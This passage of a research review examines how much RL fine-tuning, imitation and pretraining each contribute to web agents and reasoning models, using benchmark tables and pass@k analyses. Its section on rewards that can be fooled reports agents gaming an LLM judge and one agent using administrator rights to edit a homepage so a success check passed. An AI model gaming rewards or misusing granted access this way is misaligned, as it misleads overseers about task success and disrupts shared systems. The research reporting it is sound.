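| Vattikonda and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | MiniWoB++, familiar | 29.5 | 55.2 | 67.2 | 43.5 |
| | | MiniWoB++, new | 36.4 | 56.7 | 63.3 | 43.5 |
| | | WorkArena, familiar | 8.3 | 28.4 | 35.4 | 8.0 |
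| | | WorkArena, new | 4.2 | 26.4 | 28.8 | 11.5 |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL 4B | Average of three live-web tests | 39.3 | 52.0 | 68.4 | – |
| | Qwen3-VL 8B | Average of three live-web tests | 48.0 | 56.7 | 68.7 | – |

In every row, the agent did best after both stages. RL's share of the total gain ranges from a tenth, on new WorkArena tasks, to two thirds, for WebAgent-R1's Llama model. The smallest RL gain, 2.4 points, may be noise because the scores before and after RL each have a standard error of about 2 points. The largest is too big to be noise, since the Llama agent went from 34 to 74 successes in 165 tasks. But it may not measure RL alone, because RL on this model began from the WebRL developers' checkpoint, which may differ from the cloned model in the table.

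WebRL, an earlier RL method, uses GPT-4 to generate new practice tasks as the agent improves and trains a separate model to judge the attempts. With the same Llama model, it completed 42.4% of the tasks, only four tasks behind WebAgent-R1, which used a fixed set of tasks and simple automatic checks. Because such different methods scored so similarly, the results are better evidence for RL in general than for either method. OpenAI's o3, which had no training on these sites, completed 39.4% of the tasks when Wei and colleagues prompted it.

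Vattikonda and colleagues also show that the value of RL depends on earlier training. On familiar MiniWoB++ tasks, RL added 14.0 points without SFT and 12.0 after it, so the gains from the two stages were nearly additive. On familiar WorkArena tasks, RL made almost no difference on its own (−0.3 points) but added 7.0 points after SFT. As the third view of the debate predicts, the stages are complements there, probably because the untrained agent succeeded too rarely on these harder tasks to learn from its successes.

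### Practice on live websites

The smaller agent in *OpenWebRL* started from Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, a reasoning model from Alibaba. To make demonstrations, Yang and colleagues had a 235-billion-parameter model from the same family attempt each candidate task four times, and GPT-4.1 judged which attempts succeeded. They selected 412 successful runs on 70 websites, preferring the shortest run for each task.

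The RL stage used about 2,200 tasks, with five attempts per group. GPT-4.1 judged each finished attempt from the agent's answer, its past actions and three recent screenshots. The reward was 1 for a success, 0 for a failure and −1 for an attempt that ended in repeated formatting errors. The agent trained for 90 rounds with a limit of 15 steps per task, then for 50 rounds with a limit of 30. Training with only one of these limits gave worse results.

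A typical run called for 43,200 judgements. At one bit each, that is 5.4 kilobytes of reward information, so a very small amount of feedback can go with a gain of 16 points. (This leaves out whatever the agent learned from the pages themselves.)

Imitation alone left the 4-billion-parameter agent ten points behind the much larger model that had supplied its demonstrations. After RL, the agent averaged 68.4% and the larger model 62.3%. Vattikonda and colleagues also found that their agent beat its 70-billion-parameter teacher on familiar MiniWoB++ tasks, by 67.2% to 63.2%. On new WorkArena tasks, however, the teacher scored 44.0% and the agent 28.8%. Beating a teacher is also less impressive when only the student has received RL, since the same training would presumably have improved the teacher too.

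The two experiments that trained models of different sizes had conflicting results on whether a better starting model keeps its lead. In *OpenWebRL*, the 8-billion-parameter model started 8.7 points ahead of the smaller one and finished 0.3 ahead. WebAgent-R1's two models were almost level after cloning and 11 points apart after RL, but they came from different families. The narrowing in *OpenWebRL* may partly reflect a ceiling, since Yang and colleagues examined 100 of the smaller agent's failures and found that 51 came from blocked pages and similar problems that training would not fix.

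What did the agent learn from practice? It took shorter routes, for one thing. Its average number of steps fell from 14.0 to 8.9 over the first 80 rounds. Suppose every step has the same chance of success and any mistake is fatal. Cutting the steps by that much, with no improvement in the steps themselves, would then raise a 47% success rate to

$$0.47^{\,8.9/14.0} = 0.62$$

On Online-Mind2Web, a test of 300 longer tasks on popular sites, the agent scored 47.0% before RL and 65.0% after RL with the 15-step limit. Shorter routes could explain much of the gain. But failed attempts also tend to run long, so the agent took fewer steps partly because it succeeded more often.

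Yang and colleagues also searched the agent's reasoning for stock phrases that signal certain habits. The share of steps on which it diagnosed an obstacle, such as a human-verification page, rose from 14.2% to 23.7%, and the share on which it summarized what it had already tried rose from 14.5% to 21.4%. Because both habits were present from the early rounds, Yang and colleagues conclude that RL amplified existing patterns instead of introducing new ones. This supports Byrnes's guess that models learn such moves by imitation and then learn through RL when to use them. But searching for phrases is a crude method that would miss a new way of reasoning expressed in familiar words.

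RL also raised the chance of success within four attempts, which exceeded 90% on the three tests. In *OpAgent*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found something similar with a 32-billion-parameter model, whose lead over its starting model grew from 8.1 points with one attempt to 10.7 with five. They ran RL on the test questions, though without the answers. Four or five attempts are too few to show that the starting model couldn't do a task at all.

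### How much imitation RL needs

Wei and colleagues also ran RL on their Qwen model without cloning, and it finished slightly worse than it began. The model often left out required parts of a command, so it seldom earned a reward. If every task were equally hard, a 6.1% success rate would still produce at least one success in about 40% of groups of eight attempts. But the successes were probably concentrated on a few easy tasks, which would have left the model nothing to learn from on the rest.

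The quality of the imitation stage varies widely between studies. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, fine-tuned the same Llama model for WebArena-Lite and reached only 5.5%, against the 20.6% in the table. GRPO on the real sites raised this to 6.1%. They used about 20,000 recorded steps from roughly 2,000 sessions, around a fifth as many sessions as Wei and colleagues had. On their own, these results would suggest that neither stage works on this benchmark.

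Yang and colleagues' agent could learn through RL without first imitating demonstrations, because its starting model already completed 32.0% of the tasks on Online-Mind2Web. But it stayed about ten points behind the agent that had first imitated 412 demonstrations. The difference was greatest on the hardest tasks, where RL added 22.3 points after imitation and 2.3 without it, probably because the agent learns only from tasks it sometimes completes. In a hypothetical case, if imitation raised the success rate on a hard task from 5% to 20%, the share of five-attempt groups with at least one success would rise from 23% to 67%.

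More imitation before RL didn't improve results further. An agent trained on 1,900 demonstrations started RL relatively strong but soon stopped improving, and it finished below the agent trained on 412. The larger set was less carefully selected, so its size may not be the cause. WebAgent-R1 showed a similar pattern when Wei and colleagues added long written-out reasoning to the demonstrations. Cloning then gave 24.5% instead of 20.0%, but RL raised this only to 30.3%, compared with 33.9% for the version without the added reasoning. That final difference is six tasks out of 165, which is weak evidence. Both groups suspect that heavy imitation makes an agent explore less.

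Vattikonda and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to find when to switch from SFT to RL. They saved checkpoints during SFT, started RL from several of them, and trained 1,370 configurations, varying ten settings such as the learning rate. Repeating every configuration several times would have taken too much compute, so they drew runs at random from the pool, noted which values of the settings had produced the best run, and did this 1,000 times to see how often each value came out best.

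Switching from SFT to RL early, but not immediately, worked best. On new MiniWoB++ tasks, this matched the best result of SFT alone with about 6 exaFLOPs instead of 11. (An exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ operations, and the totals include the teacher's attempts.) Pretraining an 8-billion-parameter Llama on 15 trillion tokens takes about $7 \times 10^{23}$ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is roughly 65,000 times the 11 exaFLOPs used by SFT alone.

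The best settings also changed with the amount of SFT. Models with little SFT did well when rewards lost less than 10% of their value with each step of delay, while heavily fine-tuned models did better when rewards lost about half. Researchers who tune settings for one stage and reuse them for another can therefore credit the wrong stage, as nearly happened with WebGPT.

Even with good settings, the student never solved 14 of WorkArena's 33 tasks. These included sorting and filtering lists, which are also hard for much stronger models. The teacher rarely or never solved these tasks, so it produced few demonstrations of them, and the student's own attempts earned no reward.

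### Imitating the agent's own successes

Millidge claimed, without citing experiments, that imitating a model's own successful runs falls short of RL. Web agents now provide some.

Yang and colleagues tried this kind of imitation from the same checkpoint they used for RL. The imitating agent's success rate on Online-Mind2Web declined throughout training and fell below 30%, while RL raised the agent's rate above 50%. These figures exclude tasks that failed for technical reasons and come from a different test setup than the figures above. The comparison somewhat favors RL, because the RL run also replaced uninformative groups of attempts with new ones and the imitation run did not. On WebArena-Lite, Wei and colleagues list a version of the method at 23.0%, barely above plain cloning.

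But Vattikonda and colleagues got this method to work. With Qwen2.5 7B, they preferred it to GRPO because training was more stable. It raised the agent's score from 57.0% after SFT to 65.0% on familiar MiniWoB++ tasks, and from 25.0% to 32.5% on WorkArena. GRPO achieved similar gains with Llama. At least on short tasks, repeated practice and selection seem to matter more than the particular RL algorithm. This weakens the case for RL specifically, though agents still seem to benefit from learning from their own attempts.

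### Rewards that can be fooled

In Yang and colleagues' work, part of what RL added depended on another model's ability to recognise a completed task. When they replaced GPT-4.1 as the judge with an untuned 8-billion-parameter model, the agent earned higher rewards during training but completed substantially fewer tasks in the tests, because it had learned to satisfy the judge. A judge of the same size worked well once they had trained it on 12,500 attempts labelled by GPT-4.1, and the agent trained with it averaged 68.3%.

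Automatic checks can also fail. One WorkArena task is to order hardware through a catalogue. Vattikonda and colleagues had given their agents administrator rights, and one agent used them to put a link to the order form on its homepage. This met the condition for success, although the skill the agent had learned through RL was not the one its designers wanted to measure. The link remained in later sessions, where it confused other agents.

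### Ability borrowed from other models

All the starting models in the table had been through instruction tuning, so none was a base model. The Qwen3-VL models had also been through reasoning training that included RL, so their scores in the "before" column already include some of what RL contributed.

Much of the gain from SFT also comes from the earlier training of other models. The demonstrations for the MiniWoB++, WorkArena and live-web agents came from teacher models 9 to 59 times larger than the students, and those teachers had already been through RL or other fine-tuning. Only WebAgent-R1 learned from scripts that people had written.

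Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, improved a web agent by training it on a stronger model's output, without any RL on web tasks. They had Google's Gemini 3 Pro invent tasks on six sites, attempt them and judge the results, then fine-tuned the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on the 2,322 successful runs. Its score on WebArena rose from 31.0% to 41.5%, matching an untuned Qwen3.5 three times its size. On WorkArena, whose software was not in the training data, its score rose from 33.3% to 51.5%. The teacher's quality mattered more than the amount of data. The weaker Gemini 3 Flash produced more training examples, but students trained on them did substantially worse on WebArena.

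The WorkArena result suggests that imitation teaches an agent more than the pages it has seen. Starting models have also improved quickly. Qwen3.5 scored 33.3% on WorkArena before any of this training, roughly what Llama 3.1 8B had reached after both SFT and RL. The harnesses differed, so the comparison is loose, but changing the starting model may have raised the score about as much as SFT and RL together did for Llama. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of that improvement came from pretraining, because newer models have usually had more agent training of every kind.

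Training on human demonstrations would remove some of the reliance on distillation from other models. *WebChain* (Fan, Wan and colleagues, 2026) released 31,725 sessions that people recorded on 428 real sites, including tasks behind a login that automated collection can't reach. The sessions last about a minute each and total some 570 hours. People's clicks don't come with written reasoning, so Fan and colleagues had a model write an explanation for every step, which means even this dataset is partly distilled.

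### The harness again

Some of the largest effects in these studies come from the harness. By default, the agent in *OpenWebRL* sees only the latest screenshot but keeps all its earlier reasoning as memory. When Yang and colleagues removed that reasoning and repeated the RL, the score on Online-Mind2Web fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 47.0% that the SFT agent had scored before RL. The drop may overstate how much memory would help an agent that never had it, since SFT had taught this one to rely on its earlier reasoning. Another version of the agent scored 8.0 points lower without the short messages that report what each click did.

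Headline scores can completely hide what each training stage adds. Guo and colleagues report 71.6% on WebArena for their full system and 38.1% for their RL-trained model, even with five attempts at each task. The full system doesn't use that model. It has separate components for planning, clicking, checking and summarising, most of which run on Gemini 3 Pro, and it uses tips that people wrote for each site. A reader who saw "RL" and "71.6%" in the same summary could easily attribute the score to RL.

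Step limits also differ between studies. Yang and colleagues gave their agents 30 steps, while many of the rival scores they list came from agents allowed 100. Wei and colleagues found that a higher limit improved prompted, behavior-cloned and RL-trained agents. Comparing stages within one study avoids most of these problems.

### Agent training before fine-tuning

Some developers now teach agent skills before fine-tuning by continuing pretraining on text about agents at work. They call this agentic continual pretraining or agentic mid-training. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* describes how Alibaba's Tongyi Lab used this method to build AgentFounder, a research agent. The developers trained a true base model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, on about 300 billion more tokens.

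Most of the data involves no browsing, because running an agent on the real web to produce that much text would have cost too much. One kind starts from facts about a person, place or company. A model turns these into a difficult question, then writes a plan and a first search command, which is never run. Another kind reuses old agent sessions. At each step, a model writes several alternative actions, and a program shuffles them with the action the agent took. The training text then records the agent's choice and its result, and ends with whether the session was correct.

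The developers tested this stage by using each of three SFT datasets to fine-tune both the ordinary base model and the one with agentic pretraining. The table shows results on BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check.

| SFT data | Ordinary base model | With agentic pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| A | 26.9% | 31.4% |
| B | 28.6% | 39.9% |
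| C | 24.5% | 38.8% |

This is the clearest evidence that an earlier stage can supply agent skill, because the later stage is the same in each row. The gains were smaller on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, where they ranged from 1.0 to 5.8 points. In a shorter run with 50 billion tokens, agentic pretraining raised BrowseComp success by 4.5 points on the first attempt and by 11.9 points within three attempts. It seems to have widened the range of questions the agent could sometimes answer, as well as making the agent more reliable.

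Tongyi Lab used the same two-stage method for a later agent. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes this method as a bridge between pretraining and fine-tuning. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) reports that the agent performance of a small model trained in a similar way rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. The total gain was just over 6% across 340 billion tokens, with a significant part of it in the first 34 billion, and the gain carried over to the fine-tuned model. For coding agents, *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that such training helped with every harness tested. Recorded agent sessions were essential, since ordinary software text gave much smaller gains. The paper also reports difficulty getting a clear improvement from RL on top of strong SFT, though this is based on only one short RL run.

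Agentic pretraining makes it harder to separate the gains from pretraining and from RL fine-tuning. It uses the same loss as pretraining, so its gains count as pretraining gains if stages are classified by training objective. But AgentFounder's data includes sessions left over from earlier fine-tuning, labelled by whether they succeeded, and search results that agents can collect during RL. A model trained on this data learns partly from rewards given to another model.

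BrowseComp scores also partly test OpenAI's statement that deep research learned to browse through RL. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* lists deep research at 51.5% and an ordinary fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B, given tools but no special training for research, at 0.5%, so access to tools is plainly not enough to do well. The same list has OpenAI's o3 at 49.7%. The small gap between o3 and deep research doesn't show how much deep research gained from its extra training in browsing, because OpenAI had also trained o3 with RL to use tools before releasing it.

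## Whether RL enlarges the set of tasks a model can solve

Most published scores for web agents come from one attempt at each task, so they can't show whether RL made new tasks solvable or only made the agent more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve. Researchers test this by giving the model many attempts at each task, before and after RL, and comparing which tasks it solves at least once.

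### Pass@k and the capability boundary

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds. For a task with success rate $p$ it equals $1-(1-p)^k$. Since nobody knows $p$, researchers record $n$ attempts, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the successes $c$, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn at random from the $n$ recorded ones include no success. With 64 attempts, 2 successes and $k = 8$, the estimate is

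$$1 - \frac{\binom{62}{8}}{\binom{64}{8}} = 1 - \frac{56 \times 55}{64 \times 63} = 0.24$$

Putting the observed rate of 2/64 into $1-(1-p)^k$ would give 0.22, but this shortcut gives results that are too low on average. When $k$ equals $n$, the unbiased estimate for a task is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise, so one lucky attempt can decide it.

A model's capability boundary is the set of tasks it solves at least once in many attempts. The boundary depends on the number of attempts and on how researchers sample the model's answers. Many use top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at each step, for example by keeping only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. The model then can't produce an answer that needs a discarded token, although it could under another setting.

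### Where the curves cross

The best-known comparison of this kind is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue, Chen and colleagues. For mathematics, they compared true base models (Llama 3.1 8B and several sizes of Qwen2.5 up to 32 billion parameters) with versions that other groups had trained from them with RL alone. The problems ranged from grade-school level to AIME, with up to 1,024 attempts at each. They also tested models for code and visual mathematics, most of which had already been instruction-tuned.

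The RL-trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On one test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 7B themselves and tested it during training. The table gives the percentage it solved of 821 held-out competition problems and of MATH500, an easier set of 500 problems.

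| RL steps | Competition, 1 attempt | Competition, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in single-attempt success came in the first 150 steps, when the boundary of what the model could solve had barely moved. The 0.8-point difference on the competition problems is about seven problems, and on MATH500 the RL-trained model was slightly ahead. Of the six RL algorithms compared, three finished a little above the starting model on the competition problems and three a little below. The clear loss came later, and by step 450 the model had been through its 2,000 training problems almost 29 times. Its score on those problems was still rising quickly, while its score on new ones had nearly stopped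 rising, so some of the narrowing may come from repeating a small training set.

The lists of solved problems are consistent with the curves. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once, and the RL-trained model solved 19 of those and no others. In a sample of coding problems, four were solvable only before RL and one only after it. Splits of 4 to 0 and 4 to 1 could each easily arise by chance, so the argument depends on the same pattern recurring across many models and tests.

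A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning scored well above its base model at every $k$. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation, unlike current RLVR, can introduce new ways of reasoning. But R1 learned to reason partly through RL, so the comparison shows that a small model can gain from a better teacher but gives little evidence about how the teacher improved.

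### Getting more from the starting model

If RL mainly makes a model choose its best existing answers more often, a better way of sampling should do the same with no training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by drawing whole answers with probability proportional to

$$p(x)^{\alpha}$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability the model gives to answer $x$. With $\alpha = 4$, the value they used, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

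Developers often use a simpler way to sharpen a model: they lower its temperature, which applies the same power to each token separately. This can favor a different first token than sharpening whole answers does. Suppose the only possible answers are ab, with probability 0.40, and ba and bb, with 0.25 each. (This example, from Karan and Du, leaves out the remaining 0.10.) With $\alpha = 2$, low temperature makes b the more likely first token, because $(0.25 + 0.25)^2 = 0.25$ is greater than $0.40^2 = 0.16$. Sharpening whole answers makes a more likely, because 0.16 is greater than $0.25^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.125$, and a leads to the most likely answer.

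Nobody can compute these probabilities over all possible answers, so the method approximates them. It generates 192 tokens at a time. After each block, it repeatedly picks a random earlier point, regenerates the text from there, and keeps or rejects the new version based on its probability under the model. It uses no reward or answer checker. On MATH500, the method generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, though *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy from a version that is 7 to 40 times faster.

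The table gives accuracy on a single final answer. The RL models had trained on mathematics only, and HumanEval is a coding test.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Sharpened answers | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
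| Qwen2.5 7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |

On MATH500, sharpening recovered about 86% of RL's gain and, unlike RL, did not reduce the number of problems solved within many attempts. Low temperature alone, which requires no extra compute, recovered more than half of the gain. The result on a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, is less informative because RL barely improved its MATH500 score and lowered its HumanEval score, which made RL a weak baseline.

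The method was much less effective in a later test on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared it with RL on Qwen3 base models, starting from a lowered temperature of 0.6. On MATH500 it recovered 18% of the RL gain for the 4-billion-parameter model. On AIME 2024 it scored 9.6%, compared with 10.0% for standard sampling and 23.1% for RL, and the share of AIME responses that ended with no answer nearly doubled. Sharpening seems to work when the model's most probable answers are usually right. On hard problems they often aren't, and an RL-trained model has the advantage because it has learned from a checker which answers were correct.

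### Lucky answers and longer training

Counting successes over many attempts also gives credit for lucky answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 tries. Language models don't guess uniformly, but a weak argument that happens to end in the right number counts as a success.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed CoT-Pass@K, a version of pass@k that requires correct reasoning as well as a correct answer. They argue that it reveals an improvement from RLVR that ordinary pass@k misses, and that RLVR encourages correct reasoning even though it rewards only the answer.

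An example with GRPO shows how that could happen. Suppose sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 10% of the time, and the model reasons soundly in 20% of attempts. The average reward is then 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Sound attempts receive an average advantage of $(0.9-0.26)/0.44 = +1.5$ and unsound ones $(0.1-0.26)/0.44 = -0.4$, so training favours sound reasoning even though nobody checks the reasoning itself.

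Yue and colleagues read the reasoning themselves to check whether correct answers were lucky guesses. Among grade-school problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, 24 of 25 had at least one correct solution with valid reasoning. For the RL-trained model, the count was 23 of 25. On AIME, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found valid reasoning for 5 of the 6 hardest problems they could judge, compared with 4 of 6 after RL. These counts are small, but they make it unlikely that luck explains most of the base model's successes. Coding tests support the same conclusion, because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by accident.

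Another reply is that the RL runs were too short. Nvidia's ProRL paper reported that prolonged RL training enabled a model to solve tasks it had initially failed on every attempt, and *CoScale-RL* (2026) cites it for the claim that longer RL can itself extend the boundary. Length can't be the whole explanation, since the boundary in Yue and colleagues' own run shrank as training went on. The choice of training tasks probably matters too. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) found that ordinary RLVR raised pass@256 in some cases and lowered it in others, leaving it slightly below the starting model's on average. The paper argues for choosing training problems based on the model's current boundary.

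### Combining known skills

A model that can do two things separately may still fail to combine them. If it solves each half of a two-part problem 90% of the time, it should solve the whole about 81% of the time. A much lower rate would mean that combining the parts is a separate skill, which RL might be able to teach.

The evidence is mixed. Yuan and colleagues reported in 2025 that RL can teach a model to combine simple skills it already has. *Select and Improve* (2026) did not reproduce that result using chains of algebra problems, in which each part depends on the previous answer. When the model had seen two-part chains during SFT, RL on chains of three to five parts improved it substantially. When it had seen no chains, RL did not help, even though the model could solve the parts separately. One likely reason is that a model that never completes a chain gets no reward to learn from.

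*OMEGA* (2025) trained models with RL on pairs of mathematical skills, one skill at a time. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but mostly failed on problems that needed both. Training on combined problems works better. In *Composition-RL* (2026), practice on two-part problems raised average accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter model. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the single skills, while practice on single skills may not be enough for the combination. An agent that has separately learned to search and to fill in forms may therefore still need practice on tasks that require both.

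The gains from RL can extend to kinds of solution absent from training. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, the model could handle more numbers than it had practised with, and it found solutions with an unfamiliar structure. It learned solutions that split the work evenly between two halves before it learned long lopsided ones.

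All these models except the smallest had pretraining data that nobody can fully search, so the combinations may not have been new to them. Zhang, Neubig and Yue avoided this problem by pretraining a 100-million-parameter model on artificial word problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then ran RL separately on four ranges of difficulty. They counted an attempt as a success only if every step was correct, which rules out lucky answers.

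On problems with up to 10 operations, RL improved first-attempt accuracy but never pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 on those problems and also on ones with 15 to 20, where its success had been close to zero. This is the clearest demonstration that RL can enlarge the set of tasks a model can solve, though the small model already knew each operation and learned to carry out longer chains of them. It also helps explain Yue and colleagues' results, because school and competition mathematics is common in pretraining data. The paper suggests training on tasks that the model usually fails on the first attempt but solves within many, and choosing new ones as it improves.

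### Learning when to use a reasoning step

Byrnes guessed that models learn reasoning moves by imitation and learn when to use them through RL. The guess drew on Venhoff and colleagues' (2025) interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings. According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, they found that base models already have moves such as backtracking and checking an answer, and that reasoning models mainly learn when to use them.

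Zhang, Lu and colleagues let a base model write its own answers except where its most probable next token differed from that of its RL-trained counterpart. At those positions, about 4% of the total, they inserted the RL-trained model's choice. On 120 AIME problems, this raised first-attempt success from 10.0% to 18.4%, nine tenths of the way to the RL-trained model's 19.3%. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the RL-trained model always did, recovered about a third of the gain.

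The RL-trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work. When the researchers forced the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, its success rate fell to 4.5%. That fits the idea that RL teaches a model when to check. However, in the successful answers they examined, about three quarters of the inserted tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and less than 3% were openings and pauses. RL's contribution seems to be spread over many small choices, only some of which look like decisions to use a particular move.

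In this experiment, the base model solved 61.6% of tasks with 256 attempts and the RL-trained model solved 61.4%, while the mixture of the two solved 67.5%. The mixture's lead over the RL-trained model is unlikely to be chance, but its lead over the base model might be. RL had therefore taught the model useful choices but also made its attempts more alike, and a pass@k curve shows only the combined effect.

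### A search agent with 64 attempts

Yue and colleagues thought the limits they had found might not apply to agents that interact with an environment over many turns. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this on an agent that searches for information. They extended pass@k to pass@(k,T), the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each is limited to $T$ rounds of searching. Increasing $k$ can make up for unreliability, while increasing $T$ lets the agent use one result to decide on the next search, as when it must find a film's director before it can look up the director's nationality.

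Zhai and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned, and trained it in two ways on the same 200 questions from HotpotQA. Each question needs facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. For SFT, they built one example session per question from the dataset's notes on which paragraphs contain the evidence. For RL, they used GRPO with groups of eight attempts and rewarded only exactly correct answers.

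They then tested each model on 100 comparison questions, 100 two-step questions and 100 mathematics problems. Comparison questions need two searches that the agent can plan from the start, whereas two-step questions need a second search that depends on the result of the first. The mathematics problems, with no search tool and no training, served as a control. The table gives the percentage solved, with up to five searches allowed on the comparison and two-step questions.

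| Test | Attempts | Starting model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 42.5 | 42.7 | 43.3 |
| | 64 | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Comparison questions | 1 | 18.6 | 39.8 | 27.8 |
| | 64 | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two-step questions | 1 | 36.3 | 27.4 | 33.5 |
| | 64 | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On two-step questions, the RL-trained agent did slightly worse than the starting model with one attempt but overtook it at around four attempts. Its lead was largest at 64 attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had seen. SFT reduced the number of questions the agent could solve. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL enlarges what an agent can do when a task requires it to build one search on another. Because RL and SFT used the same questions, they attribute the difference between the two methods to how the agent learns.

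The lead of four questions is too small to support the first conclusion. Five questions became solvable after RL and one stopped being solvable. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. A similar gain also appeared in the control, where SFT raised the mathematics boundary by five problems without any training in mathematics. With 150 training steps left, the RL agent had solved only 78 two-step questions.

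The comparison with SFT gives stronger evidence. Nine questions were solvable only after RL and one only after SFT, a split that would happen by chance about 2% of the time. But the SFT sessions all followed one template, and training on them made the agent's searches less varied. In 64 attempts at a question, the agent made an average of 15 different sequences of searches after SFT, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 after RL. The RL run also took 55 hours, compared with 12 minutes for SFT. The result is good evidence that copying a narrow set of examples can reduce an agent's range, but weaker evidence about SFT on varied sessions or on the agent's own successes.

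Failing 64 times also does not prove that a model cannot solve a task. A model that succeeds on 0.1% of attempts has a 94% chance of failing all 64. The next table gives the highest success rate that remains plausible, at the 95% confidence level, after a run of failures.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

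When successes are rare, the set of tasks a model can solve can also appear to change by chance. If two models each solve a task 1% of the time and each gets 64 attempts, there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them ever solves it. A dozen such tasks would yield a total of six apparent gains and losses on average, as many as Zhai and colleagues counted between the starting model and the RL-trained one.

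The RL-trained agent's lead on two-step questions also doesn't seem to depend on building one search on another. With only one search allowed, it solved 71 of the questions within 64 attempts, and the starting model solved 67. With five searches, they solved 81 and 77, so the lead was again four questions. Many of the questions evidently needed no second search, perhaps because the model knew or guessed the remaining fact. The search tool was also much simpler than the web, since it chose from ten paragraphs for each question, two of which contained the evidence.

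Zhai and colleagues explain the gain as reweighting, in which RL shifts probability towards strategies the starting model already had. They base this on three analyses. First, the RL agent's search queries were fairly predictable to the starting model, and its reasoning was less so, which suggests that the change lay in how the agent used what it found. This is weak evidence by itself, because reasoning is usually harder to predict than a short query. Second, the RL agent kept the starting model's variety of searches. Third, when the researchers gave one model's search results to the other, the number of correct answers changed by only one or two out of about 80.

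The five questions that only the RL-trained agent solved fit this account. In each, the starting model's first search found the name needed for the second search, but the model then repeated the original question, searched too narrowly or picked the wrong name. The RL-trained agent copied the right name into its next search. The starting model could certainly copy a name from a paragraph.

The RL-trained agent may also have solved more questions simply because its attempts were slightly more varied. Raising the starting model's temperature might have had the same effect. Zhai and colleagues did not vary the temperature, but they list doing so among the most important next tests, along with trying a 14-billion-parameter model.

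### Longer tasks and other agents

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the closest follow-up so far, covers more tasks with models of about the same size, mainly Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. After RL, the agents outperformed their starting models at every number of attempts up to 128, on tasks that included calling software tools, querying databases and working in a computer terminal. The result held with three RL algorithms. In *OpenWebRL*, RL had also raised the rate of success within four attempts on live websites.

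The lead depended on how many turns the agent had. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the 4-billion-parameter model solved within eight attempts, before and after GRPO.

| Task | Quarter of the turns: before | After | All turns: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzle | 30.3 | 28.7 | 61.6 | 72.4 |
| Programming with test results | 34.0 | 29.2 | 48.3 | 59.0 |
| Calling software tools | 3.0 | 2.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 |
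| Database queries | 23.1 | 23.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |

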